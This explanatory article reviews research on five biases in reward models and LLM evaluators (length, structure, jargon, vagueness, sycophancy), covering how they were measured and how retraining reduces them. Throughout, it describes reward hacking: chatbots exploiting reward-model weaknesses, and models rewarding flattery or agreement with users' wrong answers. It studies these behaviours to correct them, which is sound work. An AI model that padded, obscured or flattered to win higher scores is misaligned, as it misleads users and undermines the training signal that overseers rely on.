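# Flattery, fluff and fog: biases in reward and preference models

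## What is a preference model, and which five biases did the study examine?

A preference model is a machine learning model that stands in for human judgement of a chatbot's answers. Some preference models score a single answer, while others compare two answers and pick one. Developers use them because they cost much less than human annotators and can judge far more answers. They are useful only to the extent that they reward what people value, and researchers have repeatedly found that they reward surface features instead, such as length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models for five such features together, whereas most earlier work had documented one bias at a time.

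Anirudh Bharadwaj, Chaitanya Malaviya and Mark Yatskar of the University of Pennsylvania wrote the paper with Nitish Joshi of New York University. They first released it in June 2025, revised it in March 2026 and presented it that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

### How human choices train a chatbot

A reward model is a preference model that gives a single answer a numerical score, which developers use to train a chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers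 that score well.

The human data usually consist of choices between two answers, because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Their survey takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. Someone asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One model replies only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, as one would expect, since Zuma had left office years before. But that answer is also longer and more cautious, so the annotator's reason is unclear from this choice alone. Anything a reward model learns about the relative worth of accuracy, length and caution has to come from the pattern of wins over many thousands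 of pairs.

Most reward models connect scores to choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100.

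To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with a small component that outputs one number. They use the model to score both answers in each recorded pair, then compute a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Any feature that helps separate chosen answers from rejected ones can reduce it, even if that feature played no part in the annotators' reasons.

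The last step trains the chatbot itself. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution that makes some answers to a given question likely and others rare. The policy generates answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many batches, and no person needs to read the answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues warn that otherwise the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without any real improvement.

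An LLM evaluator does a similar job with less preparation. It is a general language model, such as GPT-4o, that receives a question, two answers and a written instruction to choose the better answer. It gives a verdict rather than a score, and developers combine the verdicts into win rates to rank chatbots. Many also use the verdicts as a cheap replacement for human choices in training data. Instructions alone do not guarantee a fair comparison. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots, which includes an instruction to ignore length. Two later tests that rely on LLM evaluators, AlpacaEval and WildBench, correct their scores for length statistically.

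### The five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate all five features with answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" For each feature, they give a base answer and a perturbed answer that has more of the feature. The paper's title names three of the features: flattery (sycophancy), fluff (length) and fog (vagueness). The other two are structure and jargon.

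Length becomes a bias when a model favours longer answers whose extra words add nothing of substance. In the paper's example, the base answer says in ten words that exercise is good for the heart, the muscles and stress. The perturbed answer makes the same three points in forty-one words, with phrases like "muscular fortification through resistance training". It also adds a recommendation of thirty minutes a day and a good deal of technical vocabulary, so the example changes more than length. Bharadwaj and colleagues guess that length tends to accompany thoroughness in the training data, and that models pick up on length because it is the easier signal. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had already found that length correlated with human choices in the datasets used to train reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models' scores have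 correlated with length, regardless of the quality of the content, since RLHF was first used on language models.

Structure bias is a preference for bullet points and numbered lists even where ordinary prose would suit the question better. In the example, the base answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in one sentence, and the perturbed answer puts the same three items in a numbered list. The authors suspect that lists appear too often among the answers that annotators chose. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had already found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, bold type, links and emojis. It also showed that a reward model could develop a strong format bias when less than 1% of its training data was biased.

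Jargon is specialised vocabulary that the question does not call for. The base answer states that exercise helps maintain a healthy blood pressure and body weight, and the perturbed answer rewrites this using the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". If technical terms happen to be common in highly rated answers, a preference model could learn to treat them as a sign of quality, and a chatbot trained on its scores would sound expert without being more helpful.

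Vagueness can also give a false impression of knowledge. The study defines this bias as a preference for many broad claims over a few specific ones. In the example about exercise, the specific answer traces one chain of effects, from less visceral fat (the fat around the internal organs) to less inflammation and a lower risk of diabetes, while the vague answer lists help with weight, better body composition, support for health and enhanced well-being. The proposed cause differs from the one for jargon. Annotators may penalise vague statements less often because they are hard to prove wrong.

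Vagueness in this sense is different from hedging, because a vague answer can still be confident. Reward models may favor vagueness but penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put an admission of uncertainty in front of wrong answers, and all five reward models they tested tended to score the answers lower with the admission than without it.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating the user's stated opinions and assumptions when a neutral answer would serve better. The exercise question contains no opinion to agree with, so the perturbed answer instead flatters the user by saying they are "absolutely right to ask" and praising the "insightful question". For this bias, *Flattery, fluff and fog* hypothesises that annotators more often chose the sycophantic answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues,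 2023) offers some support. Its analysis of 15,000 pairs of answers found that human choices somewhat favoured answers matching the user's beliefs, other things being equal, though they also favoured truthful answers.

More recent work suggests this guess is too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far the answers in three datasets of human choices validated the user. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people chose the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the shares were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user's claim was true. One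 exception was Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots. Voters there strongly favoured validating answers even when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open chatbot models after each training stage. After instruction tuning, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This is good evidence that preference data are not the main source of sycophancy in those chatbots. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because all three families used preference training methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

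### When a useful feature becomes a bias

None of the five features is a fault in itself. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, a cardiologist writing to another cardiologist needs technical terms, and agreeing with the user is right when the user is right. Lambert notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers. His example is Starling Beta, a 2024 chatbot whose answers grew longer under RLHF while it climbed ten places in the Chatbot Arena rankings. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore want a preference model to favour the perturbed answer about as often as people do, rather than to ignore these features.

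Suppose that people choose the list version of an answer over the prose version 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model matches this preference if it scores the list 0.2 points higher. If it scores the list one point higher, it predicts that 73% of people will choose the list, and the extra 0.8 points are the bias.

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct answer in two versions, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. A sound model should rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. An older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse because they had learned to give long answers lower scores,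 even when the answers were correct.

Errors of this size can be harmful even in a model that gets most comparisons right, because RLHF trains a policy to raise the model's scores. Overoptimization means pushing a policy so far towards a proxy score that true quality stalls or falls while the score still rises. In RLHF the proxy is the reward model's score, and Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable there because that score is only a learned approximation of what people want.

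If a reward model adds half a point to any answer with a list in it, and two answers are otherwise equally good, the predicted preference for the one with a list rises from 50% to 62%. A developer could easily overlook that. During training, however, a list can add the same half point on every question, and the algorithm uses only the total score, so half a point for bullet points counts as much as half a point for a better explanation. As Zhang and colleagues point out, changing an answer's format is also usually easier than improving its quality.

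## How were the biases measured, and how large are they?

A simple way to test a reward model for length bias is to score many answers and check whether longer ones score higher. The result can mislead, because long answers also tend to be more thorough or better formatted, and the model may be rewarding those qualities instead. For example, Fein and colleagues found that one Skywork model's scores rose with length on RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models (a rank correlation of 0.27), even though it was one of the newer models that gave lower scores to long answers to mathematics problems.

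Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two versions of the same answer, known as a counterfactual pair, that were meant to differ in only one feature. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both versions.

### Rewriting every answer twice

A language model asked to change one thing usually changes other things too. To deal with this, the study used a method from *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), by Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o first answers the question normally. It then rewrites that answer to add the feature, which gives the perturbed answer, and rewrites the perturbed answer to remove the feature, which gives the base answer. The preference model compares only the two rewrites.

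Reber and colleagues illustrate the reason with film reviews full of typos and a trivial feature, whether the review begins with a vowel. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model gives it −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant, it also corrects the typos without being asked, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrites the review again to restore the vowel. The text stays free of typos and the score stays at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

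The method still worked when the researchers made the problem worse by adding typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the typos increased, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

RATE depends on two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction, so GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. The other is that the score is a sum of two separate parts:

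score = f(feature, unchanged content) + g(side effects)

A typo must then lower the score by the same amount whether or not the review begins with a vowel. If both assumptions hold, g has the same average in both rewrites and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Reber and colleagues proved that the average difference is then an unbiased estimate of the feature's effect on the score.

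That proof covers the average difference in score, whereas the bias study mostly counts how often the perturbed answer wins. If a feature adds 0.1 points in nine pairs and subtracts 0.9 points in the tenth, its average effect is zero, yet the perturbed answer wins 90% of the pairs. Side effects that average out over many pairs can also decide which answer wins when two scores are close.

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. A study that uses their method should therefore find less length bias than the older correlations suggest.

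### The questions, the models and the raters

"Flattery, fluff and fog" tests each feature with 100 questions. For length, structure and jargon, the questions come from Chatbot Arena, filtered to keep only inoffensive, single-sentence questions in good English. Testing for sycophancy requires a user who expresses an opinion, so 100 questions were generated for it, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, 78 questions about language-processing research come from KIWI, a human-written collection, and 22 more were generated on similar subjects. Scientific questions were chosen because they call for detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would clearly be a fault.

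The four reward models came from the Gemma and Llama families and had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs, which many leading open reward models use. A quirk in that collection could appear in all four models, so they are not independent tests. The three LLM evaluators were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2024 and 2025.

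For every feature except vagueness, *Flattery, fluff and fog* recruited 300 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people judged each pair. They could choose either answer or declare a tie, and they had to explain their choice in writing. The majority vote became the human verdict. For vagueness, three of the paper's authors judged the pairs because many of the questions required expert knowledge. Removing ties and split votes left between 85 and 98 pairs for each feature.

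### Skew and miscalibration

The study reports two numbers for each feature:

skew = pairs in which the judge prefers the perturbed answer ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree ÷ all pairs

A reward model prefers the perturbed answer if it gives that answer the higher score, even by a small margin. Skew therefore measures how often the model prefers the perturbed answer, not how much higher it scores. "Flattery, fluff and fog" also measures the skew of human raters and treats it as the target for the model. "Miscalibration" here means only that the model disagrees with people, whereas in statistics it means that a model's stated probabilities don't match how often things happen.

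The two numbers constrain each other. On length, the reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the human majority did so in 33.7%. Suppose that the models chose the longer answer in every pair where people did. They would still have chosen it in another 26.4% of pairs, so miscalibration cannot be lower than that. If models and people had chosen independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 53% of pairs:

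0.601 × 0.663 + 0.399 × 0.337 ≈ 0.53

Reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. At these rates, the two must disagree on at least 26.6% of pairs, and they would disagree on about 49% if their choices were independent. The study reports disagreement on more than 50%. With only 91 pairs, the small excess over 49% could easily be chance, but the result suggests that the reward models' choices were unrelated to which particular answers people would accept jargon in. A rule that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people on only 20.9% of pairs.

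### Results for each feature

The table compares the reward models with the human raters. Two entries are inferred from the study's averages, as explained below.

| Feature | Human skew | Reward model skew | Disagreement if independent | Actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 19% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 53% | at most about 44% (inferred) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 49% | over 50% |
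| Vagueness | roughly 10–20% (inferred) | about 61% | about 57% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | similar or slightly lower | about 50% | 40.6% |

Structure had by far the highest skew, but people liked structured answers just as much as the reward models did, so by the study's standard the models had no structure bias. Their low disagreement with people is not very impressive, because a rule that always chose the structured version would have disagreed with people on only 10.5% of pairs.

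On length, most people preferred the shorter answer, while the reward models tended to prefer the longer one. The gap of 26 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error on the human figure is about 10 points either way. Disagreement between the models and people averaged 39.4% over the five features. Given the figures for the other four, disagreement on length was at most about 44%, below the 53% expected if the models' choices were independent of people's. The models were therefore at least somewhat more likely to choose the longer answer when people did too.

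Vagueness probably produced the widest gap between human and model skew. The gap averaged 20.5 points across the five features, or 102.5 points in total. Length and jargon account for 53 of these points and structure for none. The reward models' skew on sycophancy was close to the human figure, so most of the remaining 49.5 points must come from vagueness.

On sycophancy, reward models and people chose the more agreeable answer about equally often overall, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs.

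The LLM evaluators preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people, so they must have disagreed with the human majority on at least a quarter of the pairs. They also favoured vague answers much more than people did, and their disagreement with people was greatest on length and vagueness. GPT-4o judged pairs in which it had written both answers, so a general preference for its own prose would not obviously favour the sycophantic one.

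### Sycophancy when the user is wrong

Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested were sycophantic. They used questions with known answers and had the user suggest a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is [wrong option]". They counted only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. With the suggestion added, the models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

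This does not contradict the earlier study, because the two measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how far an answer validated the user, often on questions of taste with no correct answer. They compared the reward models with people, so a skew of 50% counted as unbiased if people had the same skew. In the test by Fein and colleagues, agreeing with the user meant being wrong, so the right rate of agreement was zero. A reward model could match people's taste for a friendly tone and still reward a chatbot for repeating a user's mistake.

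The same researchers tried to remove several biases from inside the reward models. For sycophancy, they averaged a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) over answers that agreed with the user, and subtracted the average over answers that disagreed. This difference gave them a direction in the space of activations. They then deleted the part of each answer's activations that lay along this direction before the model computed its score.

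The equivalent procedure substantially reduced the length and uncertainty biases but was less effective against sycophancy. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it cut one Skywork model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also cut how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Results were worse for a model from the Allen Institute for AI on mathematics questions, where agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and acceptance of useful ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The direction that represents deference to the user seems to also carry information that the models need.

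### What else the rewrites changed

RATE cancels a side effect only if it appears in both rewrites, but some of the study's instructions can cause side effects that appear in only one. GPT-4o was told to make answers longer and "change *nothing* else", but it is hard to lengthen an answer without adding facts, as in the paper's example about exercise. Shortening tends to remove such facts, so the side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first assumption. Part of the 60.1% may therefore reflect a preference for extra information.

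For jargon, the first rewrite was meant to suit "a technically proficient audience" and the second to suit non-experts. The pairs therefore compare an answer for specialists with one for the general public, which is not quite the same as testing needless jargon. Prolific participants usually chose the plain version, as one would expect.

The vagueness pairs may also differ in structure. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer groups its claims under headings, while the specific answer is ordinary prose. Reward models that choose the structured version in nine pairs out of ten could favour the vague answer partly because of its headings.

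The appendix also seems to misprint the instruction for the second structure rewrite, which should tell GPT-4o to remove the lists and headings. The printed text is identical to the sycophancy instruction, which tells GPT-4o to remove language that agrees with the user. If the authors really used it, both versions of an answer could have kept their structure, and it would be hard to explain why people preferred one of them 89.5% of the time.

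These problems make it less certain which feature caused people and models to disagree. They do not undermine the finding that the two disagree, because both judged the same pairs.

### Human majorities as a standard

The human verdicts were also unreliable. Flattery, fluff and fog measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing by coin toss would average 75% on this measure. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, and they were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 length pairs. They tended to prefer shorter answers overall, but different raters could easily have reached a different verdict on any particular pair. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such verdicts, so some of the 40.6% on sycophancy is probably noise.

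Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the raters for that bias were co-authors of the paper. They knew the purpose of the rewrites and had chosen questions for which a vague answer would be a fault. Their votes are good evidence of what language-processing researchers want from answers in their own field, but weaker evidence of what other users want.

Flattery raises a further difficulty because people may like it even when it does them no good. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, crowd-workers compared answers that corrected a misconception with persuasive answers that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The workers did not hold these misconceptions themselves and could not use the internet. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train the chatbot Claude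 2 chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

Flattery may be more persuasive to the people who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they still rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The Prolific participants in the bias study read answers to someone else's opinion, so their 50% may understate how much the person with that opinion would have liked the agreeable version.

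The choice of raters can even reverse the result. In the analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena voters preferred validation by a margin of 23.4 percentage points, even when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred less validation on such claims, by 2.3 points. A reward model that matched the Chatbot Arena voters would count as unbiased by the study's definition, but it would still reward a chatbot for telling people that they had behaved well when they had not.

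## Do the biases come from training data, and does retraining remove them?

All four reward models in the study were trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of the biases. They took 2,500 of the roughly 80,000 pairs and recorded which features the chosen and rejected answers had. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and used GPT-4o to label features such as jargon.

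### Imbalances in the training data

In pairs where only one answer was structured, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure was 54.4% for pairs where only one answer was jargon-laden.

These shares give a rough idea of what a reward model could learn. If its only information about two answers were that one was structured, it would minimise its average loss by giving that answer a 65.5% chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this requires a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points. The same calculation gives jargon a bonus of 0.18 points. A real model also uses the content, so a smaller bonus may minimise its loss, for instance if structured answers tend to be more thorough and the model rewards thoroughness directly.

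Skew doesn't measure the size of a win, so even a bonus of 0.18 points can produce a high skew. So a reward model that scores the structured version higher in 89.5% of counterfactual pairs has not necessarily exaggerated the 65.5% in its training data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with an answer being preferred. The correlation ranges from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that answers with more of the feature tend to win. On the counterfactual pairs, it averaged −0.12 for the human raters and +0.36 for the reward models. The researchers took this as a sign that reward models turn slight imbalances in their training data into much stronger preferences.

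That explanation works best for jargon, which the annotators of the training data slightly favoured and the raters of the counterfactual pairs disliked. It works less well for length and vagueness, whose correlations with human choices were about the same in the training data as in the counterfactual pairs. The raters mostly preferred the shorter and more specific answers, so the annotators probably did too, if only slightly. Amplifying that preference would produce a reward model that gives long and vague answers lower scores, but the actual models gave them higher scores. The models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies length and vagueness, such as headings or wider coverage of a topic, or the bias may come from the language models they were built on.

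The sizes of the two averages are also hard to compare, because a reward model always ranks a given pair the same way, whereas the human judgments were noisy. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

A more direct test is to change the training data and see whether the bias changes too. Zhang and colleagues produced a strong format bias with a small share of biased pairs. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested gender stereotypes. They altered preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations, then trained reward models on the altered labels. The more labels they altered, the more stereotypical recommendations the chatbots trained with those reward models gave. Biased labels can therefore cause bias, but Bharadwaj and colleagues ran no such experiment on the Skywork collection, so it is unclear how much of each bias came from that data.

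### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds training pairs that mark an answer rewritten to show the bias as the worse one. The procedure has four stages:

1. GPT-4o labels both answers in each Skywork pair for the feature. Length needs no labelling, because a program can measure it.
2. The researchers keep pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add it, and the original chosen answer remains the preferred one.
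3. For some features, they add ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, so that the new data do not differ too much from the old.
4. They continue training the reward model on the combined data.

The researchers made 1,000 rewritten pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. They also added 250 ordinary examples each for structure and jargon. The second stage is puzzling for length, because the researchers count the longer answer as having the bias. Taken literally, that rule would leave almost no pairs in which neither answer has the bias.

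To see why the new pairs change the scores, suppose that a reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 points and the rejected answer 1.0. The gap is +1 and the loss is 0.31. GPT-4o then adds jargon to the rejected answer, and the model's bias raises that answer's score from 1.0 to 2.5. The gap falls to −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.97. Training can bring the loss back to 0.31 by removing the bonus for jargon.

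Nothing in the loss stops the correction there. If the model goes on to deduct a point for jargon, the gap grows to +2 and the loss falls further, to 0.13. In every rewritten pair, the answer with the feature is labeled worse, so penalizing the feature lowers the loss even if people like it.

### How much did the retraining change?

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table gives the changes for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

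| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Change in miscalibration expected from skew alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | +7.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −15.0 |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | −5.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | about 0 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −18 to −24 |

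Only jargon and vagueness have intervals for the change in miscalibration that exclude zero, and these two features account for all of the average improvement. The other changes could be due to chance. However, the intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the results before and after retraining as coming from separate sets of pairs. The models judged the same pairs both times, so a paired comparison would usually be more precise.

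After retraining, miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the original models chose structured responses exactly as often as people did and sycophantic ones slightly less often. The retrained models chose the structured version about 80% of the time, while people chose it 89.5% of the time.

The last column is not from the study. It shows what would happen if retraining made a model choose the feature less often without making it any better at recognising where people want it. For choices made independently of people's, the earlier calculation of disagreement simplifies to:

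disagreement = h + s × (1 − 2h)

Here s is the model's skew and h is the human skew. For jargon, h is 0.209 and s fell by 25.8 points, so disagreement should fall by 25.8 × 0.582 ≈ 15 points. It fell by 17. Averaged over the five features, disagreement should fall by 6 to 7 points, and it fell by 6.9. CDA therefore seems to have reduced the models' preference for each feature regardless of context. That helps when a model favors jargon far too much, but it doesn't train the model to distinguish a cardiologist, who may want technical terms, from a patient, who may not.

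Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the models to reduce three biases at once, using 500 rewritten pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on length, from 47.5% to just over 23% on jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% on vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, nearly as much as when they targeted each bias separately.

The researchers used RewardBench to check whether retraining had damaged the models' general judgement. RewardBench is a fixed set of answer pairs that tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, covering ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. Scores hardly changed after retraining on single biases and fell by about 0.9% on average after the joint retraining. This is reassuring, though the researchers call RewardBench a coarse measure of how useful a reward model will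 be.

The tests of bias were also easier than they might look, because GPT-4o produced the rewrites for both training and testing from the same instructions. A reward model could therefore have learned to penalise only GPT-4o's particular way of adding jargon. Testing on rewrites by people or another language model would show whether the correction works beyond GPT-4o's rewrites.

### Pairs that isolate the feature

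The two answers in a counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) pair differ in quality as well as in the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the answer that was already worse, so training can also reduce the loss by making the reward model more sensitive to whatever made that answer worse. Pairs of equal quality would better isolate the feature.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) came closer to this for length. Suppose that a reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a short answer, B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to match B's length while keeping its meaning. If the model now prefers B, its first choice depended on length, and the researchers add a training pair that marks B as better than the shortened A. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has lost detail or accuracy, to train the model to focus on content. The label in the first kind of pair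 comes from a reward model's own preference at matched length, so it is only as good as that model's assessment of content.

They retrained a small open reward model on about 412,000 such pairs and tested it on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which means the model lost its strong preference for length but still scored no better than chance. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after. The experiment shows that retraining can remove a length bias, but because this model could barely tell good answers from bad ones to begin with, it doesn't show whether retraining would make a more accurate model worse.

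Kim and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Accuracy on the length test stayed at 24.8%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used LoRA for all their retraining, which may be one reason length improved less than jargon. Another may be their input limit of 512 tokens, which would cut off the end of many long answers.

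*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, a method that doesn't require a list of biases. It uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a given question, such as accuracy. The language model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The resulting "causal pairs" teach the reward model to respond to substance.

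CROME also uses "neutral pairs" to teach the reward model what to ignore. In one example, two answers discuss the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy, but the researchers attach them to a question about two standards for computer cables. Neither answer is any use, so they label the pair a tie. The loss for a tie is:

−½ × [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises if either answer pulls ahead. A neutral pair therefore gives the model no reason to replace a liking for a feature with a dislike of it, as a CDA pair does.

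CROME raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 79.1% to 85.5%. A version that compares two answers directly improved from 81.2% to 87.8%. Srivastava and colleagues tested this version on 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 65.3% to 83.1%, so the model became less dependent on length even though no training pairs targeted length.

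The neutral pairs account for only part of the improvement. Compared with using causal pairs alone, adding neutral pairs raised the model's score by about two points on RewardBench but lowered it by about one point on reWordBench, which tests whether a model's choices stay the same after changes such as paraphrasing.

The researchers also tried building the rewrites around five surface features, including length, formatting and emojis. RewardBench accuracy was clearly lower than when they used qualities chosen for each question. This is a reason for caution about CDA, which also targets surface features, although RewardBench measures general accuracy and not whether a model's preferences for those features match people's.

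### Would ordinary extra training have done as well?

Any further training can change a reward model, so a fair test of CDA has to compare it with further training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no such comparison.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one for a very similar method. They trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices, and used the explanations to find features that the reward model rewarded where people disagreed with its choices. These features included padding, polished language and needless repetition of the user's details. As in CDA, GPT-4o then added each feature to rejected answers. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better and that only the rewritten answer had the feature.

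The researchers mixed these targeted pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, giving each reward model 1,056 to 1,622 pairs in total. The comparison models received the same number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the original model, the model retrained on ordinary pairs only, and the model retrained on the mix. The first two benchmarks test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general judgement.

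| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Training on ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. Without this comparison, all of the improvement would have appeared to come from the targeted pairs. The targeted pairs did help further, particularly on JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX and RM-Mistral scored 4 to 5 points higher than with ordinary training. For the newer Skywork model, the advantage was less than half a point on both benchmarks.

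These shares may not carry over to CDA. He and colleagues drew their ordinary pairs from the Skywork collection, which is newer than FsfairX and RM-Mistral, so those two models could learn a good deal from the pairs. The models in the CDA experiment had already been trained on that collection and would probably have gained less from more of it. Ordinary pairs also probably would not have cut the models' skew on jargon by 26 points, because annotators slightly favoured jargon in those pairs.

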